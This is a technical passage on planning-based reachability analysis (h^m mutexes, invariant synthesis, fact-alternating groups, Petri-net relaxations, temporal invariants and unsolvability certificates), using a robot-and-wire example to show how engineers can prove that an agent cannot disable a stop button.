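2. **At-panel and hatch-open are mutex.** They are not both true at the start. Go-panel adds at-panel but deletes hatch-open. Pull-lever adds hatch-open and deletes nothing, but it requires at-lever. The robot would have to be at the lever and the panel at once, which step 1 excludes.
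3. **Wire-cut is unreachable.** Only cut-wire adds it, and cut-wire requires the pair from step 2.

*h*¹ made all four facts possible, so its over-approximation contains all 16 states. *h*² leaves only the five states that were enough for the hand proof that the wire is safe, and the program finds them from the action model alone.

Proving that the agent has no influence on X usually requires at least *h*². In the paired model, differ becomes true when X is true in one copy and false in the other. If people can change X, then X being true on the left and X being false on the right are each possible separately, so *h*¹ always leaves differ undecided. Suppose a caretaker can lock the office that contains the stop button, but the agent cannot. Locking the door changes both copies, so *h*² shows that the office is never open in one and locked in the other. Pressed therefore never differs between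 them, and *h*² proves that the agent has no influence on the button.

### When pairs are not enough

Suppose the wire is behind three locks, which all start closed. Opening any lock closes one of the other two, and the robot chooses which. That gives six actions, none with preconditions. A seventh action cuts the wire and requires all three locks to be open.

The robot can get any two locks open. For instance, it can open lock 1 and then lock 2, closing lock 3 both times. It can never have all three open, because whenever it opens one, it closes another.

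| Test | What it finds | Result for wire-cut |
|---|---|---|
| *h*¹ | Each lock can be open | Undecided |
| *h*² | Each pair of locks can be open | Undecided |
| *h*³ | The three locks are never open together | Unreachable |

In the *h*³ proof, the triple is false at the start and every action that adds one of its facts deletes another, so no action can make all three true.

With *k* locks that work the same way, the robot can open any *k* − 1 of them but never all *k*, so the engineers would need *h*ᵏ. No fixed *m* is enough for every model. Haslum proved that each model has some *m*, no larger than its number of facts, that gives exact answers, but this *m* can be far too large to use.

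Even finding every mutex pair can be as hard as planning, and *h*² is fast because it misses some. Blum and Furst show the hardness by splitting a planning problem's goals into two halves and adding an artificial fact for each half, which the agent can achieve only by achieving that half. The two artificial facts are mutex exactly when the original problem has no solution.

Rewriting the model sometimes helps. In the lock example, the engineers could replace the three facts with one variable with eight values, one for each combination of open and closed locks. No action leads to the value "all open", so *h*¹ is enough to prove that the wire is safe. But each extra lock doubles the number of values.

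*Using Coarse State Space Abstractions to Detect Mutex Pairs* (Sadeqi, Holte and Zilles, 2013) describes a method that considers two values at a time, treats all others as interchangeable and searches the much smaller model that results. Every mutex it reports is real, but how many it finds can depend heavily on how the model is written. It provably finds all the mutex pairs in one version of the blocks world and found none in another.

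Haslum's *h^m(P) = h^1(P^m)* (2009) gives a general way to rewrite a model so that *h*¹ on the new model gives the same result as *h*ᵐ on the original. The new model has one fact for every set of up to *m* old facts. It also has a version of each action for each set of up to *m* − 1 other facts that stay true while the agent takes it. In the hatch example with *m* = 2, one version of pull-lever keeps at-panel true, and it requires the new fact "at-lever and at-panel". No version of go-panel keeps hatch-open true, because go-panel deletes it. The new actions have no delete effects, since the choice of versions already accounts for the deletes. Engineers who have only an *h*¹ program can use this method to test pairs or triples, although Haslum says that computing *h*ᵐ directly usually takes less time and memory.

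### What larger sets cost

For a model with 1,000 facts, the number of sets grows as follows:

| Size of set | Number of sets | Memory at one bit per set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 125 bytes |
| 2 | 499,500 | 62 kilobytes |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 21 megabytes |
| 4 | 41,417,124,750 | 5.2 gigabytes |

Time becomes a problem before memory does. In each round, *h*² combines every action with every fact that might stay true alongside its effects. With 1,000 actions, that is about a million combinations. *h*³ combines every action with every pair of such facts, or about 500 million combinations. The test may need many rounds.

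Haslum's 2006 thesis compares *h*¹, *h*² and *h*³ on blocks-world problems and on planning observation flights for an unmanned aircraft, with a four-hour limit per problem. *h*² detected all the invariants of the form "at most one of these facts is true" in both domains. *h*³ gave more accurate estimates, but it slowed the planner down in the blocks world and barely helped with the aircraft. Haslum concludes that if *h*² isn't good enough for a problem, increasing *m* alone is unlikely to help.

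That conclusion is about finding plans quickly, and every problem in the experiment had a plan. Engineers who want to prove that a stop button is safe can let a program run for days, and need to do so only once for each version of the model. For them, *h*³ is worth trying whenever *h*² leaves the question undecided.

The algorithm in *A Systematic and Complete Algorithm to Compute Higher Order Exclusion Relations* finds mutexes of every size but is practical only for small problems. Saarland University's *hm_heuristic.h*, part of the software for a student planning project, lets the user choose *m*, but according to a comment in the code, it is very slow.

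Testing larger sets only where they matter saves effort. In the lock example, the only triple that matters is the one the cutting action requires. The result is still sound if the program treats every unexamined set as possible. Shrinking the model also saves effort. In *Symmetry-Based Task Reduction for Relaxed Reachability Analysis*, Röger, Sievers and Katz (2018) remove some interchangeable objects, such as trucks parked in the same place, run the test on the rest, and recover the results for the missing trucks by swapping names. This made finding mutexes substantially faster in several domains. Other methods look directly for mutex groups, large sets of facts of which at most one can be true at a time.

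### Reading the result

Kvarnström divides states into "possibly reachable" and "definitely unreachable", which are good names for the two results. Planning software often uses "reachable" less precisely, for any fact the test could not exclude. Wire-cut is "reachable" in this sense under *h*¹, even though the robot can never cut the wire, so the label is not evidence of danger.

The engineers can learn more by tracing how the test reached the fact. For wire-cut, *h*¹ used pull-lever to open the hatch, go-panel to reach the panel and then cut-wire. In the full model, the hatch shuts at the second action and cut-wire is not applicable. This failure shows which pair of facts a stronger test has to track. If the sequence had worked, it would have been a real plan for cutting the wire.

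The layer in which a fact first appears also gives a lower bound on the number of actions the agent needs to make the fact true. Without the spring, *h*¹ gives a minimum of two actions for cutting the wire, and *h*² gives three, which is the actual number needed. If a robot returns to exactly its starting state after every ten actions, and the protected fact first changes in layer 15, the robot cannot change that fact between resets, even if it could with more time.

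### Negative preconditions and conditional effects

Some actions require a fact to be false. Helmert's translator treats such a requirement as always satisfied, which is sound but can miss a proof. Suppose cut-wire also requires alarm-armed to be false, but the alarm starts armed and no action can disarm it. The translator would ignore the alarm and leave wire-cut undecided. Röger and colleagues avoid this by tracking "alarm-armed is false" as a separate fact. Nothing makes that fact true, so cut-wire never becomes available. The engineers can get the same result from any *h*¹ program by adding a complementary fact, alarm-off, and making cut-wire require it instead.

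Facts that a model computes from other facts are easy to include. Röger and colleagues treat such a fact as possible once everything in one of its rules is possible.

Conditional effects happen only in some circumstances. *h*¹ treats a fact added by a conditional effect as possible once the action's preconditions and the effect's condition are all possible. *h*² needs more care because it also uses deletes, and a conditional delete may not happen. Suppose go-panel shuts the hatch only if spring-works is true. A program that assumed the hatch always shuts would report wire-cut as unreachable even if the robot could break the spring first.

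Assuming that a conditional delete never happens is sound, but then the hatch might stay open, which leaves wire-cut undecided. The engineers get a better answer by splitting go-panel into two actions. One requires spring-works and deletes hatch-open, while the other requires spring-broken and leaves hatch-open unchanged. If nothing in the model can break the spring, the second action is never applicable, and *h*² again proves that the robot cannot cut the wire. If the model includes an event that wears out the spring, the proof correctly fails.

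An action with *k* independent conditions can split into 2ᵏ versions. A more compact encoding spreads each action over several steps. Haslum notes in the 2009 paper that using this encoding to rewrite a model for *h*ᵐ changes the cost estimates but not which sets are found to be unreachable.

### Actions that take time and tasks with subtasks

An action model with durations can require one action to happen during another. *Delete-Free Reachability Analysis for Temporal and Hierarchical Planning* (Bit-Monnot, Smith and Do, 2016) gives an example with two actions. The first takes ten units of time, makes a fact *x* true when it starts and needs a fact *y* true when it ends. The second takes seven units, needs *x* to start and makes *y* true when it ends. The agent can complete the first action only by carrying out the second during it.

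A common way to test such a model is to split each action into a start and an end, with a minimum delay between them. This test correctly finds that the agent can complete both actions. But it would give the same result if the second action took twelve units and did not fit, because it sets no maximum on how long the first action can last. The test is still sound, but it leaves some unreachable facts undecided.

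Bit-Monnot and colleagues' method first ignores the conditions that an action needs at or after the time of its effect, and works out the earliest time each thing could happen. It then enforces those conditions, removes actions that cannot meet them, delays others and repeats. Their planner solved 174 of 254 problems with this method, compared with 128 when it ignored the later conditions throughout and 133 with no reachability test. These results measure how often the planner found a plan, so they only indirectly indicate how many more facts the method can prove unreachable.

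All of the improvement came from hierarchical problems, in which the agent may take an action only as part of a larger task. Ordinary reachability tests ignore tasks and treat every action as available whenever its preconditions hold. Bit-Monnot and colleagues add facts that record which tasks are required, started and ended, and make each action depend on them. With these facts, the planner solved all 28 problems in a hierarchical version of logistics, instead of 6.

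Before making a safety claim, the engineers also have to check what enforces the hierarchy. Suppose a robot may open the hatch only as part of a maintenance task, and no such task is ever required. The test would then prove that the hatch stays shut. But if the hierarchy only describes how the robot's planner chooses actions, the robot can still physically open the hatch, so the engineers should test the model without the hierarchy.

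## Finding invariants of the action model

The *h*ᵐ tests look for one kind of invariant, that certain facts are never all true together. In the hatch example, the robot is always at the lever or at the panel. This is also an invariant, but no list of impossible pairs can express it. Planning researchers have written some programs that look for a wider range of invariants and others that find a narrow range very quickly.

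Most of these programs follow a procedure that Helmert calls "guess, check and repair". The program guesses a statement, then checks whether it is true in the starting state and whether any action can make it false. If the statement is true at the start and no action can make it false, it is an invariant. Otherwise, the program changes the statement and checks it again.

Some true invariants fail this check when the program tests them alone. "The wire is whole" is an invariant of the hatch example, but cut-wire would break it in a state where the robot is at the panel with the hatch open. The robot can never reach that state, but the statement doesn't exclude it. Adding "the robot is never at the panel with the hatch open" excludes it, but pull-lever would break this new statement if the robot were at the lever and the panel at once. With a third statement, "the robot is never in two places",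 all three pass together. Because proving one invariant may require others, *An Iterative Algorithm for Synthesizing Invariants* (Rintanen, 2000) treats the search as a fixpoint calculation over many statements.

### Starting with strong statements and weakening them

Rintanen's *Regression for Classical and Nondeterministic Planning* (2008) gives a simple version of that calculation. Its candidates are clauses, which are one or more conditions joined by "or". Each condition is either a fact or its negation. The first candidates have one condition each and together describe the starting state exactly. For the hatch example, they are "at-lever", "not at-panel", "not hatch-open" and "not wire-cut".

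In each round, the program tests every candidate against every action, assuming that all the candidates from the previous round were true before the action. If an action could break a candidate, the program replaces that candidate with every weaker clause that has one more condition. For example, it replaces "at-lever" with "at-lever or at-panel", "at-lever or not hatch-open" and so on, and tests these too. If a clause fails and is already at a chosen maximum length, the program discards it.

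The test works backwards, using an operation called regression. A fact *f* is true after an action exactly when

- the action adds *f*, or
- *f* was true before and the action does not delete it.

To check whether an action can break a candidate, the program negates the candidate, replaces each fact in the result with the condition above, and adds the action's preconditions. The resulting formula describes every state from which the action would break the candidate. If this formula contradicts the current candidates, the program keeps the candidate.

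The action pull-lever would make the clause "not at-panel or not hatch-open" false if, afterwards, the robot were at the panel and the hatch were open. Pull-lever opens the hatch, so the hatch could have been open or closed before. But the robot must already have been at the panel, and pull-lever requires it to be at the lever. Regression therefore gives "at-lever and at-panel", which the candidates exclude.

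With a maximum of two conditions per clause, the first round on the hatch example goes like this:

| Candidate | Action that breaks it | Weaker clauses that survive |
|---|---|---|
| at-lever | go-panel | at-lever or at-panel; at-lever or not hatch-open |
| not at-panel | go-panel | not at-panel or not at-lever; not at-panel or not hatch-open |
| not hatch-open | pull-lever | at-lever or not hatch-open; not at-panel or not hatch-open |
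| not wire-cut | none | (the candidate itself survives) |

The table omits clauses that only add something to "not wire-cut". The second round changes nothing, so the program stops. It has proved that the robot is always in exactly one of its two places, that the hatch is open only while the robot is at the lever, and that the wire is never cut. Only the three reachable states satisfy all of these invariants. *h*² left five states because it could not exclude the two in which the robot is in neither place.

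Rintanen proves that the candidates left after *k* rounds are true after any *k* actions. Once a round changes nothing, the same candidates hold after any number of actions, so the states that satisfy them form an inductive set, meaning that no action leads out of it.

Testing for contradictions can take a long time, so the program may use a quick test that misses some. If the test misses a contradiction, the program only discards a clause it could have kept, and the analysis remains sound. The running time grows quickly with the length of the clauses, and Rintanen recommends a maximum of two or three conditions. Fišer and Komenda note that the algorithm finds every *h*ᵐ mutex and can find other invariants too, because a mutex of *m* facts is a clause that holds when at least one of them is false. But the algorithm still needs clauses with three conditions for the example with three locks,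 in which opening one always closes another.

Regression also handles conditional effects without splitting the action. If go-panel shuts the hatch only when spring-works is true, then the hatch is open afterwards exactly when it was open before and the spring doesn't work. The program substitutes that condition for "the hatch is open" in the formula.

Rintanen's algorithm helps prove that the agent has no influence on X. In the paired model, it needs only one version of each outside event, while *h*² may need many. Two of its clauses can also express the claim directly: "X is false on the left or true on the right" and "X is true on the left or false on the right". Together they mean that X has the same value in both copies, so the engineers don't need the artificial fact `differ`. In the example where a caretaker can lock the office but the agent cannot, the algorithm keeps all the corresponding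 clauses for `office-open` and `pressed`. Rintanen did not propose this use, but it follows from the algorithm.

### Counting facts in action templates

Rintanen's 2008 algorithm needs every action listed separately, such as each truck's drive between each pair of places. Helmert's 2009 algorithm works on the action templates instead, and finished in less than a second on every competition problem Helmert tried. It is this fast because it looks only for counts that never increase.

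One such statement in logistics is that, for each package, the number of locations it is at plus the number of vehicles it is in never increases. Helmert calls this total the weight. If a package starts with a weight of 1, its weight never exceeds 1, so the package is never in two places at once.

The program begins with simpler candidates, such as "the number of locations an object is at never increases". It then looks for action templates that threaten the candidate in either of these ways:

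- **Unbalanced:** the action adds a counted fact, and no delete effect is certain to remove another counted fact that was true.
- **Too heavy:** the action can add two or more counted facts at once.

Unloading a truck is unbalanced for this candidate because it adds a new location for the package. It also deletes the fact that the package is in the truck, but the candidate doesn't count that fact. The program repairs the candidate by including facts of this kind. The new candidate counts the package's locations and the vehicles it is in together, and no action can increase the total.

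If an action is too heavy, the program drops the candidate, since counting more facts cannot make the action add fewer. Helmert explains why this rule is needed with a badly written action that moves an object from two old locations to two new ones. The action removes one old location for each new one it adds, unless both old locations are the same place, in which case the object leaves one place and arrives at two.

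Two older programs work differently. DISCOPLAN, by Gerevini and Schubert, collects the threats from all actions before it repairs a candidate. It finds more kinds of invariant than Helmert's program, including statements of the form "if this is true, so is that", but it did not finish large airport problems within 30 minutes. TIM, by Fox and Long, infers the types of object in a model from how their properties change, and derives invariants from those types.

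### Proofs for any number of objects

An action template mentions no particular truck or package, so Helmert's proof covers any number of them. Engineers at a warehouse that receives new packages every day can run the program once, then check each morning only that every package starts with a weight of 1. They need a new proof if the robots gain a new kind of action.

The check on the starting state is essential. If a mistake in the records puts a package in two places, its weight starts at 2 and can stay at 2 without violating the invariant.

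A starting weight of 0 is even more useful for a safety claim, because none of the counted facts can ever become true. In a standard planning problem called Grid, a robot moves through a building with locked doors. Helmert's program proves that the robot can never lock an unlocked door, whatever the size of the building.

Rintanen, in *Schematic Invariants by Reduction to Ground Invariants*, gets general results by a different route, which is to solve a small version of the problem. Tachikawa (2024), in *Schematic Invariant Synthesis Algorithm with Limited Grounding*, explains how small it can be. For each type of object, let *A* be the largest number of objects of that type in any action template, and *P* the largest number in any fact. For clauses with at most *N* conditions, the small version needs at least

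max(*A*, *P*) + (*N* − 1) × *P*

objects of the type. If the drive action mentions two locations, the fact that a road connects two places also mentions two, and nothing mentions more, then four locations are enough for clauses with two conditions. The resulting invariants also hold on a map with thousands. Tachikawa added the method to the Fast Downward planner and found that it gave correct invariants but was far slower than Helmert's.

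### Fact-alternating mutex groups

Fišer (2020), in *Lifted Fact-Alternating Mutex Groups and Pruned Grounding of Classical Planning Problems*, proved that the mutex groups Helmert's program finds, in which at most one fact is ever true, all belong to a class with a short definition. Fišer and Komenda call a set *M* a fact-alternating mutex group if at most one of its facts is true at the start and every action *a* satisfies

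|*M* ∩ add(*a*)| ≤ |*M* ∩ pre(*a*) ∩ del(*a*)|.

The bars mean "the number of facts in", so an action must not add more facts from the group than it both requires and deletes.

To prove that such a set is a mutex group, suppose at most one fact in *M* is true when the agent takes an action. The action's preconditions are all true, so they include at most one fact from *M*, and by the inequality the action adds at most one. If it adds one, it must also delete the one that was true. Either way, at most one fact in *M* is true afterwards.

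Two pairs from the hatch example give these counts:

| Action | {at-lever, at-panel}: added | {at-lever, at-panel}: required and deleted | {at-panel, hatch-open}: added | {at-panel, hatch-open}: required and deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go-panel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| go-lever | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| pull-lever | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| cut-wire | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first pair passes, because the robot leaves one place whenever it moves to the other. The second pair fails, although it is a true mutex. Pull-lever fails the inequality because it adds hatch-open and deletes nothing. The robot is never at the panel when it pulls the lever, but at-lever is outside the group, so the inequality doesn't include it. Go-panel also fails, because it shuts the hatch as the robot arrives but doesn't require the hatch to be open, so the deletion doesn't count.

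No larger group helps, because cut-wire adds wire-cut and deletes nothing, so wire-cut cannot belong to any group of this kind. Pull-lever rules out hatch-open in the same way. The only useful result is that the robot is never in two places. That leaves the twelve states from the first hand analysis, and some of them contain wire-cut, so the test is inconclusive.

### How hard the groups are to find

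Fišer and Komenda prove that deciding whether a model has a mutex group of at least a given size is PSPACE-complete, like planning itself. Their proof, like Blum and Furst's for mutex pairs, adds an artificial element to a planning problem. Here it is an action that requires the goal and makes every fact true, including a new fact that no other action can add. If the problem has a plan, no mutex group has more than one member; otherwise, the new fact forms a mutex group with any other fact.

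For fact-alternating groups, the same question is only NP-complete. A program can check a proposed group quickly, by looking at the starting state and each action once, but finding the largest group may still take a long time.

Fišer and Komenda find the groups with an integer program, which is an optimisation problem whose variables take whole-number values. Each fact has a variable *x* that is 1 if the fact is in the group and 0 if it isn't. The solver makes the group as large as possible while obeying the definition. For the hatch example, the constraints are:

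- starting state: *x*(at-lever) ≤ 1
- go-panel: *x*(at-panel) ≤ *x*(at-lever)
- go-lever: *x*(at-lever) ≤ *x*(at-panel)
- pull-lever: *x*(hatch-open) ≤ 0
- cut-wire: *x*(wire-cut) ≤ 0.

The solution is {at-lever, at-panel}. To find more groups, the program adds a constraint requiring the next group to contain at least one fact outside the one just found, then solves again. In this example, it finds no other group. In general, this process finds every fact-alternating group that isn't part of a larger one. There can be exponentially many, but the engineers can stop at any time and keep the groups they have, all of which are correct. If they care about one particular pair, they can fix both of its variables at 1 and check whether any solution remains.

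Fišer and Komenda prove that every pair of facts in a fact-alternating group is also an *h*² mutex, so *h*² always finds at least as many pairs. On 540 competition problems, *h*² found 12.9 million pairs, the integer program 5.6 million and Helmert's translator 1.3 million. Most of the difference comes from one set of problems based on Tetris. Without them, the totals are 1.9, 1.6 and 1.3 million.

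Once all the facts in a fact-alternating group are false, none of them can become true again, because adding one requires another to be true first. *h*² mutexes lack this property. In the gorilla problem, "hungry" and "fed" form such a group. Escaping makes "hungry" false without making "fed" true, so the zookeeper can never feed the gorilla afterwards. Fišer and Komenda use this property to discard actions that make a goal impossible. Safety engineers could use it to find damage that nothing in the model can repair. For example, if "button-working" and "button-in-test-mode" form a group, any action that removes one without adding the other disables the button permanently.

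### Adding up the effects of a whole plan

The method in *Petri Net Relaxation for Infeasibility Explanation and Sequential Task Planning* (Le, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) considers how often a plan uses each action and ignores the order. It doesn't check actions one at a time.

They first translate the action model into a Petri net, a diagram in which actions move tokens between places. Each fact is a place, which holds one token if the fact is true and none if it is false. For any plan, the final number of tokens in a place must equal the starting number, plus those the actions put in, minus those they take out:

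*p*(end) = *p*(start) + *C* *t* + *s*⁺ − *s*⁻.

Here *p* lists the number of tokens in each place, *t* lists how often the plan uses each action, and *C* lists how much each action changes the token count of each place. The nonnegative corrections *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ account for effects that change nothing, such as opening a hatch that is already open.

The method also allows fractional action counts, so an action can occur half a time. This makes the equations a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. The analysis is sound because the action counts of any real plan, with suitable corrections, satisfy the equations. If the equations have no solution for a goal, no plan reaches it.

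Le and colleagues find mutex pairs by checking whether two facts can both be true at the end, using only the equations for those two places. In three sets of problems, they found as many invariants as Fast Downward, which uses Helmert's algorithm. Madagascar, a planner that uses Rintanen's algorithm, found slightly more. The method was better at recognising unsolvable problems, detecting 48 of 50, up to twice as many as the other planners. It can also report a smallest set of goals that cannot all be met together, so the user can see what to change.

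These are good results, but the method cannot prove that the robot's wire is safe. Cut-wire requires at-panel and hatch-open but doesn't change them. The Petri net represents such a precondition by removing a token and immediately returning it, so the removal and return cancel in the equations. A "plan" that uses cut-wire once from the starting state therefore satisfies every equation, and it ends with the wire cut while the robot is still at the lever and the hatch is still shut.

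Asking about the pair {at-panel, hatch-open} instead of wire-cut doesn't help, because using pull-lever twice and go-panel once adds two tokens to hatch-open and removes one, leaving one, and the robot ends at the panel. The equations omit two restrictions in the real model, where a second pull achieves nothing if the hatch is already open and the robot cannot pull the lever after it has walked away.

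The method works well when the agent can run out of something it needs. Suppose the wire is behind three locks and the robot has two keys, each of which can open any lock but breaks when used. The robot can open any two locks, so neither *h*² nor clauses with two conditions can rule out all three being open. The equations can, because opening three locks takes three keys. Here the engineers should ask whether all three locks can be open, rather than whether the wire can be cut. The cutting action requires the locks to be open but doesn't change them, so that requirement would cancel out of the equations as before.

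| Test | Robot, hatch and wire | Three locks, two keys |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-alternating groups | Undecided | Undecided |
| Petri-net equations | Undecided | Unreachable |
| *h*² | Unreachable | Undecided |
| Clauses with two conditions | Unreachable | Undecided |

Rintanen's algorithm also solves the key problem with clauses of three conditions. But with twenty locks and nineteen keys it would need clauses of twenty conditions, far more than it can handle, while the equations remain easy. If one test leaves a protected fact undecided, it makes sense to try a different kind of test before a larger version of the same one. Since each test is sound, the engineers need only one to succeed.

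### Actions that overlap in time

All these checks assume that one action finishes before the next begins. Suppose instead that the lever starts a motor, which opens the hatch five seconds later. The robot pulls the lever and immediately leaves for the panel. The spring shuts the hatch as the robot leaves, but then the motor opens it. The hatch is open when the robot arrives, so the robot can cut the wire.

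Neither action does this alone. If the robot waits for the motor before it leaves, the hatch shuts and stays shut. A program that checks each action separately, as if all its effects happened at once, would find no problem with either and wrongly report that the wire is safe.

Rintanen, in *Constraint-Based Algorithm for Computing Temporal Invariants* (2014), gives a smaller example with two actions that start at the same moment. Both require a fact *a* and delete it, then one adds *b* and the other adds *c*. Together they make both *b* and *c* true, which could not happen if they occurred one at a time, because the first would delete *a* and block the other.

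Rintanen's solution builds schedules of overlapping actions, always adding the action that starts last. The program assumes that the candidate invariants were true at every moment before that action started, then tests whether the action could make one of them false when its effect occurs, given the actions already under way. The candidates can also refer to time, for example "the hatch is shut, or the robot has been at the lever for the last five seconds". This takes much more computation than checking single actions. In one set of competition problems, the program finished only 5 of 20 within ten minutes, and the hardest problems in several sets took more than four hours.

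In *Extracting Lifted Mutual Exclusion Invariants from Temporal Planning Domains*, Bernardini, Fagnani and Smith (2017) avoid much of this computation by working on templates, as Helmert does. They divide each action into a start, a middle and an end. Some actions are safe for a candidate however they overlap with others. For the rest, the program must also show that no dangerous combination can occur. These checks take low polynomial time in the number of templates and conditions.

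Before using any untimed test, the engineers should therefore check whether the agent can start something and leave it running. If so, they can use a timed method, or split the action into a start and a separate event that completes it. In the hatch example, pull-lever would then add motor-running, and an outside event would open the hatch whenever motor-running is true. In that model, *h*² would correctly leave wire-cut undecided, because the event can occur after the robot reaches the panel.

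### Guesses from people and from samples

Engineers usually expect certain invariants, and comparing these with the program's list can expose mistakes in the model. Bernardini and colleagues give an example from Rover, a competition problem in which a vehicle collects samples. The vehicle's storage compartment should always be either full or empty, never both, but their program did not find this invariant because the action for dropping a sample contained an error. Similarly, an engineer may expect the hatch to be shut whenever the robot is at the panel. If a program doesn't confirm this, the model may lack the spring, or the program may be unable to prove the invariant, as with fact-alternating groups.

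A program can also get its guesses by running the model. Fišer and Komenda describe how Mukherji and Schubert collect reachable states by taking random actions or searching to a limited depth, then look for statements that are true in all of them. This can suggest patterns that nobody would have thought to look for.

However, those statements are only candidates, because the sample may have missed a state in which they are false. This is especially dangerous for safety claims. If disabling the stop button takes twenty actions in the right order, random actions will almost never disable it, and "the button works" will be true in every sampled state. An agent that searches for a way to disable the button may still find that sequence.

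Mukherji and Schubert suggest passing the candidates to an algorithm such as Rintanen's for a quick check. The engineers can test the candidates together, assuming that all of them are true before each action, and discard any that an action could make false. Discarding some weakens the assumptions for the others, so they have to repeat the test until every remaining candidate passes. If "the button works" is still among them, they have proved it for every reachable state, including those that the sample missed.

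## Turning the result into a certificate that others can check

Every test so far ends with a program reporting that the protected fact is unreachable, but the program could be wrong. *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) names software bugs, hardware faults and malice as possible causes.

Anyone can check a plan by carrying out its actions one at a time and seeing where they lead, but a report that no plan exists contains no actions to carry out. To discourage guessing, the first planning competition for unsolvable problems allowed the organisers to disqualify a planner from a whole family of problems if it wrongly called one of them unsolvable.

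Eriksson and colleagues make the program produce a certificate along with its verdict. A second, much simpler program then checks the certificate against the action model. If the check succeeds, it no longer matters how the first program works or who wrote it.

### The three conditions

A certificate describes a set of states, *S*, that meets three conditions:

1. *S* contains the starting state.
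2. *S* contains no state in which the protected fact has changed.
3. No action leads out of *S*. If a state is in *S* and an action is applicable there, the successor state is also in *S*.

The third condition makes *S* an inductive set. Eriksson and colleagues prove that a set meeting all three conditions exists if and only if the change is unreachable.

Suppose first that there is such a set. The starting state is in it by condition 1. Applying condition 3 once for each action in a plan shows that every state the plan reaches is also in the set. The protected fact has not changed in any of these states, by condition 2, so no plan changes it.

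Now suppose that the change is unreachable. Then the set *S* of all reachable states meets all three conditions. It contains the starting state and no state with the change. No action leads out of it, because an action taken in a reachable state leads to a reachable state.

So every true claim of unreachability has a certificate, but the certificate may be too long to write down. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) point out in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that its length grows exponentially with the size of the model in the worst case, unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, which most researchers doubt. A practical certificate therefore requires finding a set with a short description.

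Engineers can also combine certificates. If two inductive sets both contain the starting state, the set of states they share is also inductive and contains the starting state. For example, if one tool proves that the robot is never in two places and another proves that the hatch is never open while the robot is at the panel, engineers can put both statements in one certificate.

### The certificate for the hatch

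The certificate for the hatch example has three lines:

1. not both at-lever and at-panel
2. not both at-panel and hatch-open
3. not wire-cut.

In the starting state, only at-lever is true, so all three lines hold. Line 3 excludes every state in which the wire is cut. That leaves the third condition, which the checker checks by assuming that all three lines hold before an action and testing whether they still hold afterwards.

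| Action | Line 1 afterwards | Line 2 afterwards | Line 3 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| go-panel | holds: at-lever becomes false | holds: hatch-open becomes false | holds: wire-cut does not change |
| go-lever | holds: at-panel becomes false | holds: at-panel becomes false | holds: wire-cut does not change |
| pull-lever | holds: neither fact changes | holds: the robot is at the lever, so by line 1 it is not at the panel | holds: wire-cut does not change |
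| cut-wire | never applicable, by line 2 | never applicable | never applicable |

This proves that the robot cannot cut the wire. A reader can check the proof in a minute without knowing how anyone found the three lines.

If the hatch had no spring, the check would fail at one entry. Go-panel would no longer make hatch-open false. The state {at-lever, hatch-open} satisfies all three lines, but taking go-panel from it would lead to a state that breaks line 2. A failed check shows only that this certificate doesn't work, and another might. But the checker can report the action and the line, so the engineers know where to look.

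If the robot later gains a fifth action, the engineers can keep the certificate and check only the new action. An action that sounds a horn would pass, but one that props the hatch open from the panel would break line 2.

### Writing test results as formulas

The *h*ᵐ tests produce certificates with almost no extra work, because each set of facts they rule out becomes a line of the certificate, a clause stating that at least one of those facts is false.

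| Test | Example | Line in the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| *h*¹ | The hatch with its lever disconnected | not hatch-open |
| *h*² | The hatch with its lever connected | not at-panel, or not hatch-open |
| *h*³ | Three locks, where opening one closes another | not open-1, or not open-2, or not open-3 |

The complete certificate lists every set that the test ruled out, and in all three examples it includes "not wire-cut".

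The checker must be fast as well as simple. Even deciding whether any state satisfies an arbitrary formula is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Eriksson and colleagues therefore use restricted kinds of formula, and prove that a program can check each kind in time polynomial in the size of the certificate and the model.

The first kind is the Horn clause, which contains at most one fact that isn't negated. Every clause from an *h*ᵐ test is a Horn clause, because all its facts are negated. To check a line against an action, the program gives each fact two versions, one for before the action and one for after. It then assumes that the line is false after the action and looks for a contradiction, as in the regression example with pull-lever. With Horn clauses, the program can find any contradiction just by following the conclusions that this assumption forces.

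The second kind is a clause with at most two conditions, negated or not. The results of *h*¹ and *h*² also fit this form, but the *h*³ clause for the locks is too long. Rintanen's algorithm can find "at-lever or at-panel", which has two conditions but isn't a Horn clause because neither is negated.

The third kind is the binary decision diagram, a flowchart that tests one fact at a time, always in the same order, and ends in yes or no. A planner that searches through sets of states instead of single states often stores the sets this way, so when it finishes, its record of reached states is already a certificate. Results from *h*² can be too large for a single diagram, but the program can instead make a small diagram for each clause, and Eriksson and colleagues show that these are still quick to check.

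A polynomial check can still take a long time. For a model with 1,000 facts and 1,000 actions, a certificate made of pairs could involve almost 500 million combinations of a line and an action. Most need no work, because an action can break a line of negated facts only if it makes one of those facts true.

### What certificates cost in the first experiments

In 2017, Eriksson and colleagues extended the Fast Downward planner to produce certificates and wrote a separate checker. They tested both on 702 unsolvable planning problems. For each problem, the planner had 30 minutes and the checker had four hours, each with 2 GiB of memory.

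They tested two searches. One used *h*max, the single-fact test, to discard states from which the goal was out of reach. The other used merge-and-shrink, which builds a smaller version of the model by treating groups of states as one. Without certificates, the *h*max search solved 212 problems. It produced certificates for 136, and the checker verified 123. The merge-and-shrink search solved 223 without certificates and produced certificates for 191, of which the checker verified 155. Whenever the checker failed to verify a certificate, it had reached its time or memory limit.

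These programs were first attempts, and neither was highly optimised. The results also concern full searches, which may have to justify discarding thousands of separate states. The hatch needs only a single run of *h*² from the starting state, and the certificate for that run needs only its list of clauses.

A year later, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2018), in *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks*, replaced the single set with a proof in steps. The steps are about dead states, which are states that no successful plan passes through. Some of the rules are:

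- Any part of a dead set is dead, and so is the union of two dead sets.
- A set is dead if its goal states are all dead and actions can leave it only for dead states.
- If the starting state is dead, the problem has no solution.

A program can turn any certificate of the earlier kind into such a proof in linear time. In the hatch example, the "goal" is a cut wire. None of the five states that satisfy the three lines is a goal state, and no action leads from these five to any other state. All five are therefore dead, and since the starting state is one of them, no plan cuts the wire.

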